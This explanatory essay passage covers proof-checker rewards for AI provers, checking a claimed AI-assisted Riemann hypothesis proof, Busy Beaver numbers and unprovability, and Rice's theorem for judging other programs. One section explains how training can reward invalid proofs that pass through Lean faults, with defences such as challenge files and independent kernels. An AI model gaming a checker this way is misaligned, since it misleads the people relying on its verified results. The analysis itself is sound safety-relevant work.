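Ren, Shao, Song and colleagues (2025) used the 1-or-0 reward for *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. A general language model first breaks a theorem into smaller claims, and a prover tries to prove each one. The trained model proved 88.9% of the test statements in miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems. According to Lean's website, another system, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates, during the competition later that year.

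### When nobody has a proof

This training stops working on problems that are far too hard for the model. If every attempt fails, every R is 0, so b is 0, the whole sum is 0, and the model learns nothing. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of proving an open conjecture on each attempt and makes a million attempts a day. It will need about 1,000 days on average to get its first reward.

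The usual remedy is to train on easier, related statements. When AlphaProof could not solve an Olympiad problem, it generated millions of variations, such as special cases, and trained on those before returning to the original. This works only if the model can prove some of the variations and doing so helps it prove the original.

Breaking a theorem into lemmas works similarly, because each lemma can be checked separately. In 2026 Anthropic reported the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days by following a published version of Wiles's argument. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what was left to do. In the successful attempt, dozens of copies of the model worked from a shared map of which theorems depended on which. They produced about six billion tokens and proved about 30,300 theorems, 29,500 of which the final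 proof uses.

The agents could map out the lemmas because Wiles had already found a proof. On an open question, nobody knows which lemmas lead to the answer, so a model can earn thousands of rewards for proving lemmas that don't help. Anthropic's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which included 650 failed ideas, ran into this difficulty. By his own account, Alpöge chose the approach for the November proof himself, and the model then did much of the work that he could not.

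### False statements and independent ones

A prover that can only search for proofs always gets a reward of 0 on a false statement. It also gets 0 on a true statement that is too hard for it to prove, so it cannot tell from the rewards whether a statement is false or too hard.

An agent that also searches for a proof of a statement's negation can earn a reward when the statement is false. If it divides its time equally between the two searches, it takes at most about twice as long to find a proof. AlphaProof searched in both directions because automatic translation of problems into formal language often produces false statements, and refuting them still trained the program.

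A refutation can also expose a mistake in the translation. Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture in Lean as "every even number is the sum of two primes" and forgets to say that the number must be greater than 2. The program can refute this at once, because 2 is not the sum of two primes, and anyone who reads the refutation will see that the condition is missing.

If the statement is independent of Lean's axioms, the agent will never find a proof or a disproof, and no number of failed attempts shows that the statement is independent. The agent also can't earn a reward by proving independence in Lean. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, so a proof that Lean's axioms fail to prove some statement would also prove that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can prove its axioms consistent only if they are inconsistent. At most, Lean can prove that if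 its axioms are consistent, then the statement is independent.

### Accepted but not proved

A reward of 1 means that the proof checker accepted a file. The file may still not prove the conjecture, because the formal statement may not match it, the proof may rely on an extra axiom, or the software may be faulty.

Small slips can change the meaning of a formal statement. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. An author who forgets this can write a statement that is much easier to prove than the one intended. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them.

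Problem 124 in Thomas Bloom's online list of Paul Erdős's questions asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the formal version to Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, which proved it without further help. But Erdős had posed the question in three papers, and the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that two of them left out a key condition. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. Aristotle's proof was correct and Lean checked it correctly, but Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem and not "the" version.

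Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, so a proof that declares its own conclusion as an axiom will compile. This is easy to detect, because a Lean command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics should need at most three. The first says that two statements that imply each other are equal, the second that we can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third that equivalent objects become equal when we group them into classes.

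Some provers use a fourth axiom, which amounts to trusting Lean's compiler to calculate correctly. Harmonic's solutions to the 2025 Olympiad problems relied on this axiom, although people had already used compiler faults to derive contradictions from it. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, checked the uses by hand and concluded they were fine.

The DeepSeek case involved a software fault, which Niels Voss described in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion started by Rute (2025). In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were incomplete. They used a tactic that searches Lean's library for a theorem to finish the current step. When this search fails, Lean should insert a placeholder for the missing proof and print a warning, but Lean 4.9.0 sometimes omitted the warning, so the proof appeared complete. Checking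 the list of axioms each proof depends on would have revealed the gap, because Lean counts the placeholder as an axiom. Voss recalled that Lean's developers later fixed the fault by accident.

The model need not have intended to cheat. Training makes whatever earned a reward more likely, and an incomplete proof that the checker lets through earns as much as a real one. The risk is greatest on the hardest problems. Suppose each attempt has a chance q of being a real proof and a chance e of passing through a fault. The share of accepted attempts that are real is then

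q / (q + e).

Suppose each attempt has probability q of being a valid proof and probability e of being an invalid proof that the checker accepts. On an easy problem with q = 0.3 and e = 0.000001, nearly all accepted proofs are valid. On an open conjecture with q at one in a billion and the same e, only about one in a thousand is valid. An open conjecture also has no known proof to compare an accepted one with.

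Faults in the kernel itself are rarer but do occur. Mario Carneiro found one in May 2025 while writing an independent version of the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that another fault let Lean display a bogus proof of Fermat's last theorem as checked. This fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

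One defence is to keep the statement separate from the prover's work. A trusted person writes a "challenge file" that contains only the statement, with a placeholder for the proof. A separate program then checks that the prover's theorem matches it and uses no extra axioms. In December 2025 Rute called for challenge files for famous open problems and for thorough testing of Comparator, a program that does this check. He thought Comparator was in beta at best and did not know whether anyone used it. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and get a verdict.

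### The proof of 20 November 2026

Less than a year later, Levent Alpöge put a four-page note on his personal website, along with the 17-million-line Lean library of 175,187 files. Its theorems cover the Dirichlet L-functions as well as the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the note's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

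Nobody outside his circle was known to have checked any of it. Gulf News' *Claimed proof of Riemann Hypothesis could qualify for $1 million prize* reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the Riemann Hypothesis, told AFP he had not yet seen a manuscript. Hindustan Times expected that checking the stated theorem and looking for hidden assumptions could take weeks, but it took about a day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities judged the release by whether the formal statement was correct, the library compiled, the code proved that statement and no other, and the proof was valid.

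Before Alpöge began, Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. The definition is Riemann's conjecture about the zeros with one extra condition, which excludes the point 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one. Mathlib assigns a nonzero number there, so the condition changes nothing.

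In a check by Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, the compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This matters because Lean code can change what later code means, and a proof about a subtly different zeta function would be useless. Community members also wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs, Comparator and a mode of the con-leche checker, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

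To test the proof itself, people exported it from Lean as a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes. Code hidden in the original files could not run from there and interfere with a checker. By the evening of 20 November, Sutherland had these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules in Lean 4.33.1 | no errors |
| Listing the axioms behind the main theorems | only the three standard ones |
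| Running every module through Lean's kernel again | no rejections |
| nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, on the export | accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, on the export | accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, on the compiled modules | accepted all, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | no verdict, because they could not handle one definition |
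| Lean's kernel on the export | still running |

Lean 4.33.1 was one of the versions with the fault Trail of Bits had found, so a check by that version alone would have been weak evidence. The independent kernels made the result much more convincing.

By the following afternoon, Lean's official kernel and con-ron had also accepted the export, and dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same file. The Lean and Mathlib communities then certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a further check found no errors. The check included a scan of every source file for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

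Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of AI models that helped find the proof. But ordinary programs produced the verdicts, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work.

### A shorter proof and a human draft

On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof with identical theorem statements in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator and six kernels, and all of them accepted it after five hours.

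Axiom Math, the company behind AxiomProver, announced an extension to further functions on 29 November. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains that the extension openly assumes three results from the literature as axioms. An independent check found that the code compiled and used exactly those three, but somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems. The checker accepts files with or without such extra assumptions.

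Alessandro Masullo had spent nearly 12 years on a separate attempt, without AI, that aimed to cover a wider family of functions. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, released Masullo's 940-page draft a few hours after Alpöge's note. In *Hurried Announcement* (ravivakil, 2026), he explained that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had been examining the draft for months and that they had hoped to spend another year on the writing.

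About eight hours later, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they found with the help of AI models. The draft also contains a note on page 522 reminding Masullo to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. No program can score this draft as a 1 or a 0, so mathematicians have to work through it to see whether the problems can be repaired.

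The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize for Alpöge's proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

### How much credence the checks warrant

More kernels help only as long as they don't share a fault. Hindustan Times notes that people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. But they all implement the same rules, and several of them read the same exported file. Suppose each kernel has a chance r of wrongly accepting a flawed proof, and there is a chance c of a fault that fools all of them together. The chance that a flawed proof gets past n kernels is then

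c + (1 − c) × rⁿ.

If r is 1% and c is one in a million, one kernel accepts a flawed proof about 1% of the time, two kernels about once in 10,000, and three about twice in a million. Six kernels lower the rate only to about one in a million, because the shared fault is then the main risk. Con-leche and con-ron, the two checkers with formal proofs of their own reliability, reduce that risk.

How confident one should be in a proof after the checks also depends on how confident one was before them. A week before the release, forecasters were still predicting 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. Suppose a sceptic gave Alpöge's release one chance in 2,000 of containing a valid proof, and thought a flawed one would pass every check one time in a million. Passing the checks multiplies her odds by a million, from 1:1,999 to about 500:1, or 99.8% credence in the proof. Someone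 who began at one chance in ten would end at about 111,000:1.

All of this takes the axioms for granted. *The Type Theory of Lean* (Carneiro, 2019) shows that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding, for each whole number n, the assumption that there are n inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have assumed they exist for decades without finding a contradiction. The shorter proof relies on the same logic, so it gives no extra protection against an inconsistency.

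Understanding a proof is different from believing it is correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and that he noted no human yet fully understands the proof. No journal had published a complete readable account by December.

Of the several drafts, the longest has 1,687 pages and another has 1,155, and AI models did much of the writing. Root.cz reports that no one has independently reviewed either in full. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's own guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen hypotheses that it leaves unproved. The Lean code contains a full proof, but readers still have to work out from the code why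 the inequality holds.

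## Busy Beaver numbers: from computable to unprovable

A proof checker is useful to an agent only if there is a proof to find. For the Busy Beaver numbers, whether one exists depends on n. An agent can have the goal "state the correct value of BB(n)" for any whole number n. This goal is easy for n = 2, but the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle it for n = 215.

Tibor Radó introduced Busy Beaver numbers in 1962. They concern Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that Turing used in 1936. A machine has a fixed number of states and a head positioned over one cell of an endless tape, where each cell holds 0 or 1. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table, which gives either an instruction to halt or a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. BB(n) is the largest number of steps, counting the halting step, taken by any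 n-state machine that eventually halts when started on a tape of 0s.

### One state, then two

A machine with one state, A, starts by reading a 0. It either halts after one step or moves to another 0, still in state A, and repeats this forever. So BB(1) = 1.

Here is a machine with two states:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
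| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, halt |

It starts in state A on the third of the four cells shown, and it halts at the sixth step:

| Step | State | Symbol read | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

This run proves that BB(2) is at least 6. Each of the four entries in a two-state table has nine possibilities (halting or one of eight combinations of symbol, direction and next state), so there are 9^4 = 6,561 such machines. To prove that BB(2) is exactly 6, the agent has to show that each of the others halts within six steps or never halts. Some never halt because they return to an earlier configuration, with the same state, tape and head position, and repeat from there. Others move ever farther along the blank tape.

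*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) explains that proving BB(n) = B requires an n-state machine that halts after exactly B steps and a proof that every other n-state machine halts by then or runs for ever. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that BB(4) = 107. For n up to 4, an agent can now compute BB(n) with a program that runs each machine and looks for a few patterns that rule out halting.

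### Why no program computes them all

Suppose some program computed BB(n) for every n. Given any n-state machine, an agent could compute BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If the machine was still running, it would never halt. The agent could then solve the halting problem, because any program and its input can be turned into a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, writes the input and runs the program. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, so no program computes BB(n) for every n.

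The argument also works with any number that is at least BB(n), so no program can compute an upper bound on BB(n) for every n. The sequence therefore grows faster than any computable sequence.

For any single n, as with Goldbach's conjecture, some one-line program prints the right answer, and the trouble is finding out which.

### 181,385,789 machines

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be BB(5).

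Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student, started an online project called the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 to determine the fifth Busy Beaver value. Most contributors had no academic post, and some were anonymous. One of them, known only as mxdys, completed a formal proof of the value in the spring of 2024 in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The project's paper, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), describes the proof.

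There are 21^10 five-state tables, or about 16.7 trillion, but many differ only in entries the machine never uses or in the names of the states. The proof therefore starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry. It then tries every way of filling in that entry and continues with each resulting machine. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

Each one then goes through a series of deciders, which are programs that return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Turing proved that no decider can correctly return "halts" or "never halts" for every machine, so the contributors wrote many, each suited to a family of machines. One kind detects loops. Most of the others look for a set of configurations that the machine starts in and cannot leave, and that contains no halting configuration.

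Suppose a machine goes back and forth across a block of 1s, adds another 1 each time it reaches an end, and would halt only if it met a 0 inside the block. It never repeats a configuration, because the block keeps growing, but every configuration it reaches is an unbroken block of 1s with the head inside the block or at an end. None of these configurations halts the machine, so it runs forever.

None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, so contributors had to write a separate proof for each. One of the thirteen enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so simulating it would never have revealed the loop. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

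The enumeration and the deciders run inside Coq, which checks that no machine was missed. This initially took about 13 hours on a laptop. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the theorem. The proof uses one extra axiom, that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

Stérin presented the work at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing on 24 June 2026, according to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin. BusyBeaverWiki also reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July to translate most of the proof into Lean, and that the translation was complete by the 25th.

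For n = 5, then, an agent could reach its goal by proof, though people took 35 years to prove the right number after finding it. The result also makes it easy to tell whether a given five-state machine halts. A laptop can run the machine for 47,176,870 steps in seconds, and if it is still running after that, it will never halt.

### Numbers too long to write

Records for six states began modestly:

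| Date | BB(6) is at least |
|---|---|
| November 1964 | 436 |
| December 1982 | 4,208,824 |
| December 2007 | 2.58 × 10^2,879 |
| June 2010 | 7.41 × 10^36,534 |
| May 2022 | 10↑↑15 |
| June 2025 | 2↑↑↑5 |

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), and 10↑↑15 is a tower of fifteen 10s. The triple arrow repeats the double one. The calculation of 2↑↑↑5 starts with 2↑↑2, which is 4. Then 2↑↑4 is 65,536, and 2↑↑65,536 is a tower of 65,536 twos. Finally, 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is the value of that tower.

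Mxdys found the latest record-holding machine nine days after setting the previous record. Shawn Ligocki, a software engineer who has also held the record, explained how such machines work in a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. These machines repeatedly apply a fast-growing function to a number and halt when the result leaves a particular remainder. The function is multiplication for the five-state champion and a tower of powers for the six-state champion.

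Nobody could write out BB(6) in decimal, since it has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent can still state the value by naming the six-state machine that halts after BB(6) steps. That machine is either the current champion or one that nobody has yet shown to halt or run forever.

According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 machines were undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. The number had fallen from 3,571 to 1,326 during 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*. Much of the recent progress has come from AI tools. BusyBeaverWiki recorded that in August, mxdys used a language model to write proofs for 20 machines in one day, though 18 of the proofs were then awaiting review.

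The falling count is a poor measure of how much work is left, because some machines on the list are far harder than the rest.

### Antihydra

The best known of these is Antihydra, which mxdys picked out in June 2024. Blanchard and colleagues describe its behaviour by a simple rule. Start with 8, and keep multiplying by 1.5, rounding down when the result is not whole:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, …

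Antihydra halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. We can track this with a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts if the counter ever falls below 0.

Nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts. Its rule resembles the Collatz problem, which halves a number if it is even and replaces it with 3x + 1 if it is an odd number x. The Collatz conjecture is that repeating these steps from any positive whole number always leads to 1, and Dos Santos and colleagues still called it open in October 2026. Contributors call a machine like Antihydra a Cryptid, because whether it halts depends on a mathematical problem that they believe to be very hard.

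An agent can still have a credence. Suppose even and odd numbers come up as randomly as heads and tails, and let r be the chance that the counter ever drops one below its present level. Half the time it does so immediately. Otherwise it goes up by 2 and has to drop three levels, which has a chance of r³. So

r = ½ + ½r³,

and the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. After 8, 12 and 18 the counter stands at 6 and has to drop seven levels, so the chance of ever halting is 0.618^7, or about 3%. Simulations have since taken the counter past a billion. Blanchard and colleagues put the remaining chance at 0.618^1,073,720,885, which is about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395.

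An agent should not be that confident, because the numbers are not random and the model might be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues point out that poor models of this kind have produced a 100% chance of halting for machines that provably never halt. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coin-tossing model is misleading here, that possibility accounts for almost all of its doubt about Antihydra.

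For some other six-state Cryptids, the same kind of reasoning suggests that they almost certainly halt, though nobody can predict when. If one of them halts after running longer than the champion, the champion's running time is not BB(6). Another machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting.

Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system around the language model Gemini that observes a machine's run, guesses a short set of arithmetical rules for its behaviour, and proves in Lean that the rules are correct. It did this for eleven undecided six-state machines that had no documented analysis. Each machine halts exactly when its rules reach a certain kind of configuration, but nobody knows whether they do. The researchers provisionally class the eleven as Cryptids, subject to the community's agreement. An agent that wants the value of BB(6) is no closer to finding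 it, but knows more precisely what it would have to prove.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). They acknowledge that others, including Radó and Brady, have made similar predictions before.

### Progress without arrival

An agent that wants to know BB(6) can work on it indefinitely. It could run every six-state machine in parallel, one step at a time, and record the length of the longest run that has halted so far. There are finitely many machines, so this number can rise only finitely many times, and its final value is BB(6). Each rise gives a higher proved lower bound, which is real progress.

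An agent searching for a Busy Beaver number cannot tell from the search when it has found it. If the record has not changed for a long time, every remaining machine may run forever, or one may still halt. Marxen and Buntrock's five-state record stood for 35 years because it was the true value. The 2010 six-state record stood for 12 years, but several machines beat it in May 2022, and the last of them runs for so many steps that the number takes a tower of powers to express. In 2020, Aaronson conjectured that the five-state record was final because nobody had beaten it in 30 years. He was right, but similar reasoning about the six-state record would have been wrong.

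When a search stops finding longer runs, no program can tell for every n whether the record is final or a longer run is still to be found. If one could, we would run it alongside the search, wait for it to report that the record was final, and so compute BB(n), which is uncomputable. People knew they had reached BB(5) because of a proof that the remaining five-state machines never halt, and the search for longer runs did not supply that proof.

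The agent also cannot measure how far it still has to go. The record of 16 June 2025 was a tower of about 10 million tens, and by 25 June it was a negligible fraction of the new one. An agent that values larger lower bounds for their own sake always has something to do, whereas one that values only the exact value gains from a new record only if that record might be the last. A new record proves that the agent's previous answer was wrong but gives it very little information about whether the new one is right.

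### Conjectures as machines

As n grows, the machines can express more famous problems. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a 25-state machine halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of BB(25) would also settle the conjecture. A similar machine for the Riemann hypothesis has 744 states, and BusyBeaverWiki notes that Joseph Shunia published a preprint in September 2026 with one of 120 states. The November proof shows that such machines never halt, which removes one obstacle to finding BB(120) but leaves an enormous number of others.

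With enough states, a machine can search for a contradiction in ZF, which is the ZFC set theory of the earlier sections without the axiom of choice. Leaving out that axiom does not change which machines the theory can prove never halt. The machine works through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if one of them ends in 0 = 1, so it runs forever if and only if ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove that the machine runs forever unless ZF is inconsistent.

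### From 7,910 states to 215

How few states such a machine needs has been a contest since 2016, when Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described one with 7,910. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records what followed:

| States | Date | Found by | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none listed |
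| 1,919, then 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none listed |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none listed |
| 643, then 636 | July and August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none listed |
| 588, 549, then 432 | July and August 2025 | Andrew Wade | none listed |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none listed |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Rocq, with GPT and Claude |
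| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, with Claude |

Yedidia and Aaronson's machine tests a combinatorial statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of searching directly for a contradiction. Friedman has not published a proof that the statement is independent. Two days after their paper appeared, O'Rear had a far smaller machine that does search for a contradiction. Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, credits Riebel, then an undergraduate, with the first careful write-up of O'Rear's result, in a bachelor's thesis that also made the machine three states smaller.

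People write these machines as programs in a more convenient language and compile them into tables of states, so they can reduce the number of states by improving the program, the compiler or the choice of axioms. Wade's machine omits the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. This is safe because ZF without that axiom is consistent exactly when ZF is.

A small mistake could easily go unnoticed in a table with hundreds of rows, and it might make the machine run forever for reasons unrelated to set theory. Formal verification of the three most recent machines is therefore as important as their size. Before October, every bound depended on people reading the code correctly.

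AI tools helped both to find and to check these machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki's bulletin, a Twitter user called Mira claimed a 387-state machine, found with GPT-6 Astra, on 22 September and had reduced it to 256 states by the end of the month. The wiki's record does not list those versions. It took people more than nine years to get from 7,910 states to 432, and then ten days in October to get from 335 to 215.

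### Why the value would prove consistency

Suppose ZF proved that BB(215) = b for some particular number b. ZF can prove the result of any finite calculation, including that the 215-state machine is still running after b steps. Together, these two facts would let ZF prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the value of BB(215) or any particular upper bound on it.

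ZF can nevertheless refute every wrong value. If a proposed value is too small, running the 215-state machine that takes the most steps before halting refutes it. If the value is too large, a finite calculation shows that no 215-state machine halts after exactly that many steps. Given enough time, an agent that reasons in ZF can therefore rule out any wrong value it considers, but it can never confirm the right one. A logical inductor working from ZF would never become certain of the right value either, because it never becomes certain of any sentence independent of its axioms.

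Oscar Cunningham observed that Peano arithmetic, though much weaker than ZF, can prove that ZF is consistent if we add the true value of BB(215) as an axiom. Somebody who was told this value, b, could in principle confirm that ZF is consistent by running the 215-state machine that halts if ZF is inconsistent for b steps and seeing that it doesn't halt.

### Adding an axiom

An agent that accepts stronger axioms can prove more. Set theorists study axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets exist, and some of these imply that ZF is consistent. For example, an agent that adds the existence of a subtle cardinal to ZFC as an axiom can prove that the 215-state machine never halts.

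This does not let it prove the value of BB(215), because it would also have to determine whether every other 215-state machine halts, including any that encode problems the new axioms cannot settle. The stronger system also has a limit. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC with arbitrarily large subtle cardinals. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(493).

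For any given n, some true axiom settles the value of BB(n). There are only finitely many n-state machines, so a list of those that never halt would be enough, as would the sentence "BB(n) = b" with the right b. When a reader asked Aaronson whether adding ever stronger axioms would settle more and more values, he replied that it would, if we could define the axioms using Turing machines. But then the axioms could "cheat" by containing the values. An agent that adopted such an axiom would have to already know the answer or guess it.

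An agent might adopt as an axiom that the current champion's running time is BB(6). If this is false, some other six-state machine runs longer before halting, and the record of its run contradicts the axiom. So if the axiom is consistent with Peano arithmetic, it is true. But if it is false, the agent may have to wait longer than the universe will last to see the contradiction.

### Where the threshold lies

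If ZF proves the value of BB(n), it can also prove the value for every smaller n, because running all the smaller machines for BB(n) steps shows which ones halt. So there is a smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n), and it cannot prove the value for any larger n either. ZF can prove the value of BB(5), because the Coq proof uses no technique that ZF lacks, so the smallest such n is between 6 and 215.

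In a 2020 survey, Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot determine the value of BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot determine BB(10). After the record lower bounds of June 2025, he wondered whether he should say 7, 8 or 9 for set theory. A commenter asked why a larger lower bound should matter, since ZF can handle plenty of enormous numbers. Another replied that very fast growth often goes with independence, and that the records show how complicated the behaviour of very small machines can be. Aaronson admitted, "Truthfully I have no idea", but thought he should lower his guess.

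The 215-state machine is weak evidence of where the threshold really is. When the record was 745, the Busy Beaver researcher Nick Drozd noted that long-running machines that people designed did much worse than those they found by searching, and he thought the true threshold was probably about 10 or even lower. But all the record machines were designed, and an undesigned machine that ZF cannot settle would be hard to recognise, because we could not tell its purpose from its table.

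For n between 7 and 214, an agent therefore does not know whether the proof it wants exists in ZF. It can raise the lower bound, rule out particular machines and assign probabilities to where the threshold is, but years of failure would look much the same whether a proof was hard to find or did not exist.

Even the value of BB(6) might be unprovable in ZFC. In 1972 John Conway proved that no program can decide every problem in a general class that includes Collatz-like problems. Dos Santos and colleagues note that this does not show that any particular Cryptid is independent of ZFC, and they call the idea speculative for six states. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a proof that the axioms cannot settle Antihydra would show that it never halts, so an agent that accepted the proof could rule it out when determining BB(6).

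## Goals about what another program will do

An agent can also have goals about programs that other people wrote. Suppose it wants to deal only with programs that will cooperate with it. It receives the text of each program that offers a deal, and has to accept or refuse. The text determines what the program will do, so the agent needs only the result of a computation, not further observation.

### Rice's theorem

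Call two programs equivalent if, on every input, they either both halt with the same output or both run forever. Suppose that whenever a set C contains a program, it also contains every equivalent program. By Rice's theorem, if C contains some programs but not all, then no program, given the text of an arbitrary program, always correctly outputs whether that program is in C.

The programs that output "cooperate" when they receive our agent's text form a set of this kind. Equivalent programs give the same reply to the same text, and some but not all programs cooperate. So no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it cooperates.

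The proof uses any such test to solve the halting problem. Let L be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose L is not in C. Pick any program q that is in C. Given a program P and an input x, write a new program R that first runs P on x and then, if that run ends, runs q on R's own input. If P halts on x, R is equivalent to q, so it is in C. If P runs forever on x, R runs forever on every input, so it is equivalent to L and is not in C. A test for C, applied to R, would therefore reveal whether P halts on x, and Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. If L is in C, the same argument works for the set of programs outside C, because a test for one set is also a test for the other.

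### What the theorem leaves open

Like Turing's result, Rice's theorem rules out only a single test that is right about every program, so the agent can still judge individual programs. A program that consists only of "output 'cooperate'" obviously cooperates, and a proof can settle much harder cases.

The theorem also does not apply to behaviour within a time limit, because equivalent programs can run at different speeds. An agent can find out whether a program cooperates within a million steps by running it for that long. There is not always a much faster way, though. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that any test that is always correct about the first T steps must run for essentially T steps on some program.

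The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them.

Finally, a test that may answer "unknown" can avoid ever being wrong, if only by always giving that answer. Pérez-Acle shows that every rulebook that approves only compliant programs fails to approve some compliant program only slightly longer than the rulebook. A longer rulebook can approve that program, but it then misses another. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concludes that the hard cases come from adversaries and are not typical.

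### Tests that are allowed to miss some cooperators

An agent can literally achieve the goal of dealing only with cooperators by refusing everybody. The only drawback is that it loses good partners. Suppose a deal with a cooperator earns $2, a deal with a defector loses $1, and 60 of every 100 programs cooperate. Dealing with all 100 earns $80, and using a perfect test would earn $120. A test that approves 45 of the cooperators and no defectors earns $90, so it is better than dealing with everyone even though it turns away 15 cooperators.

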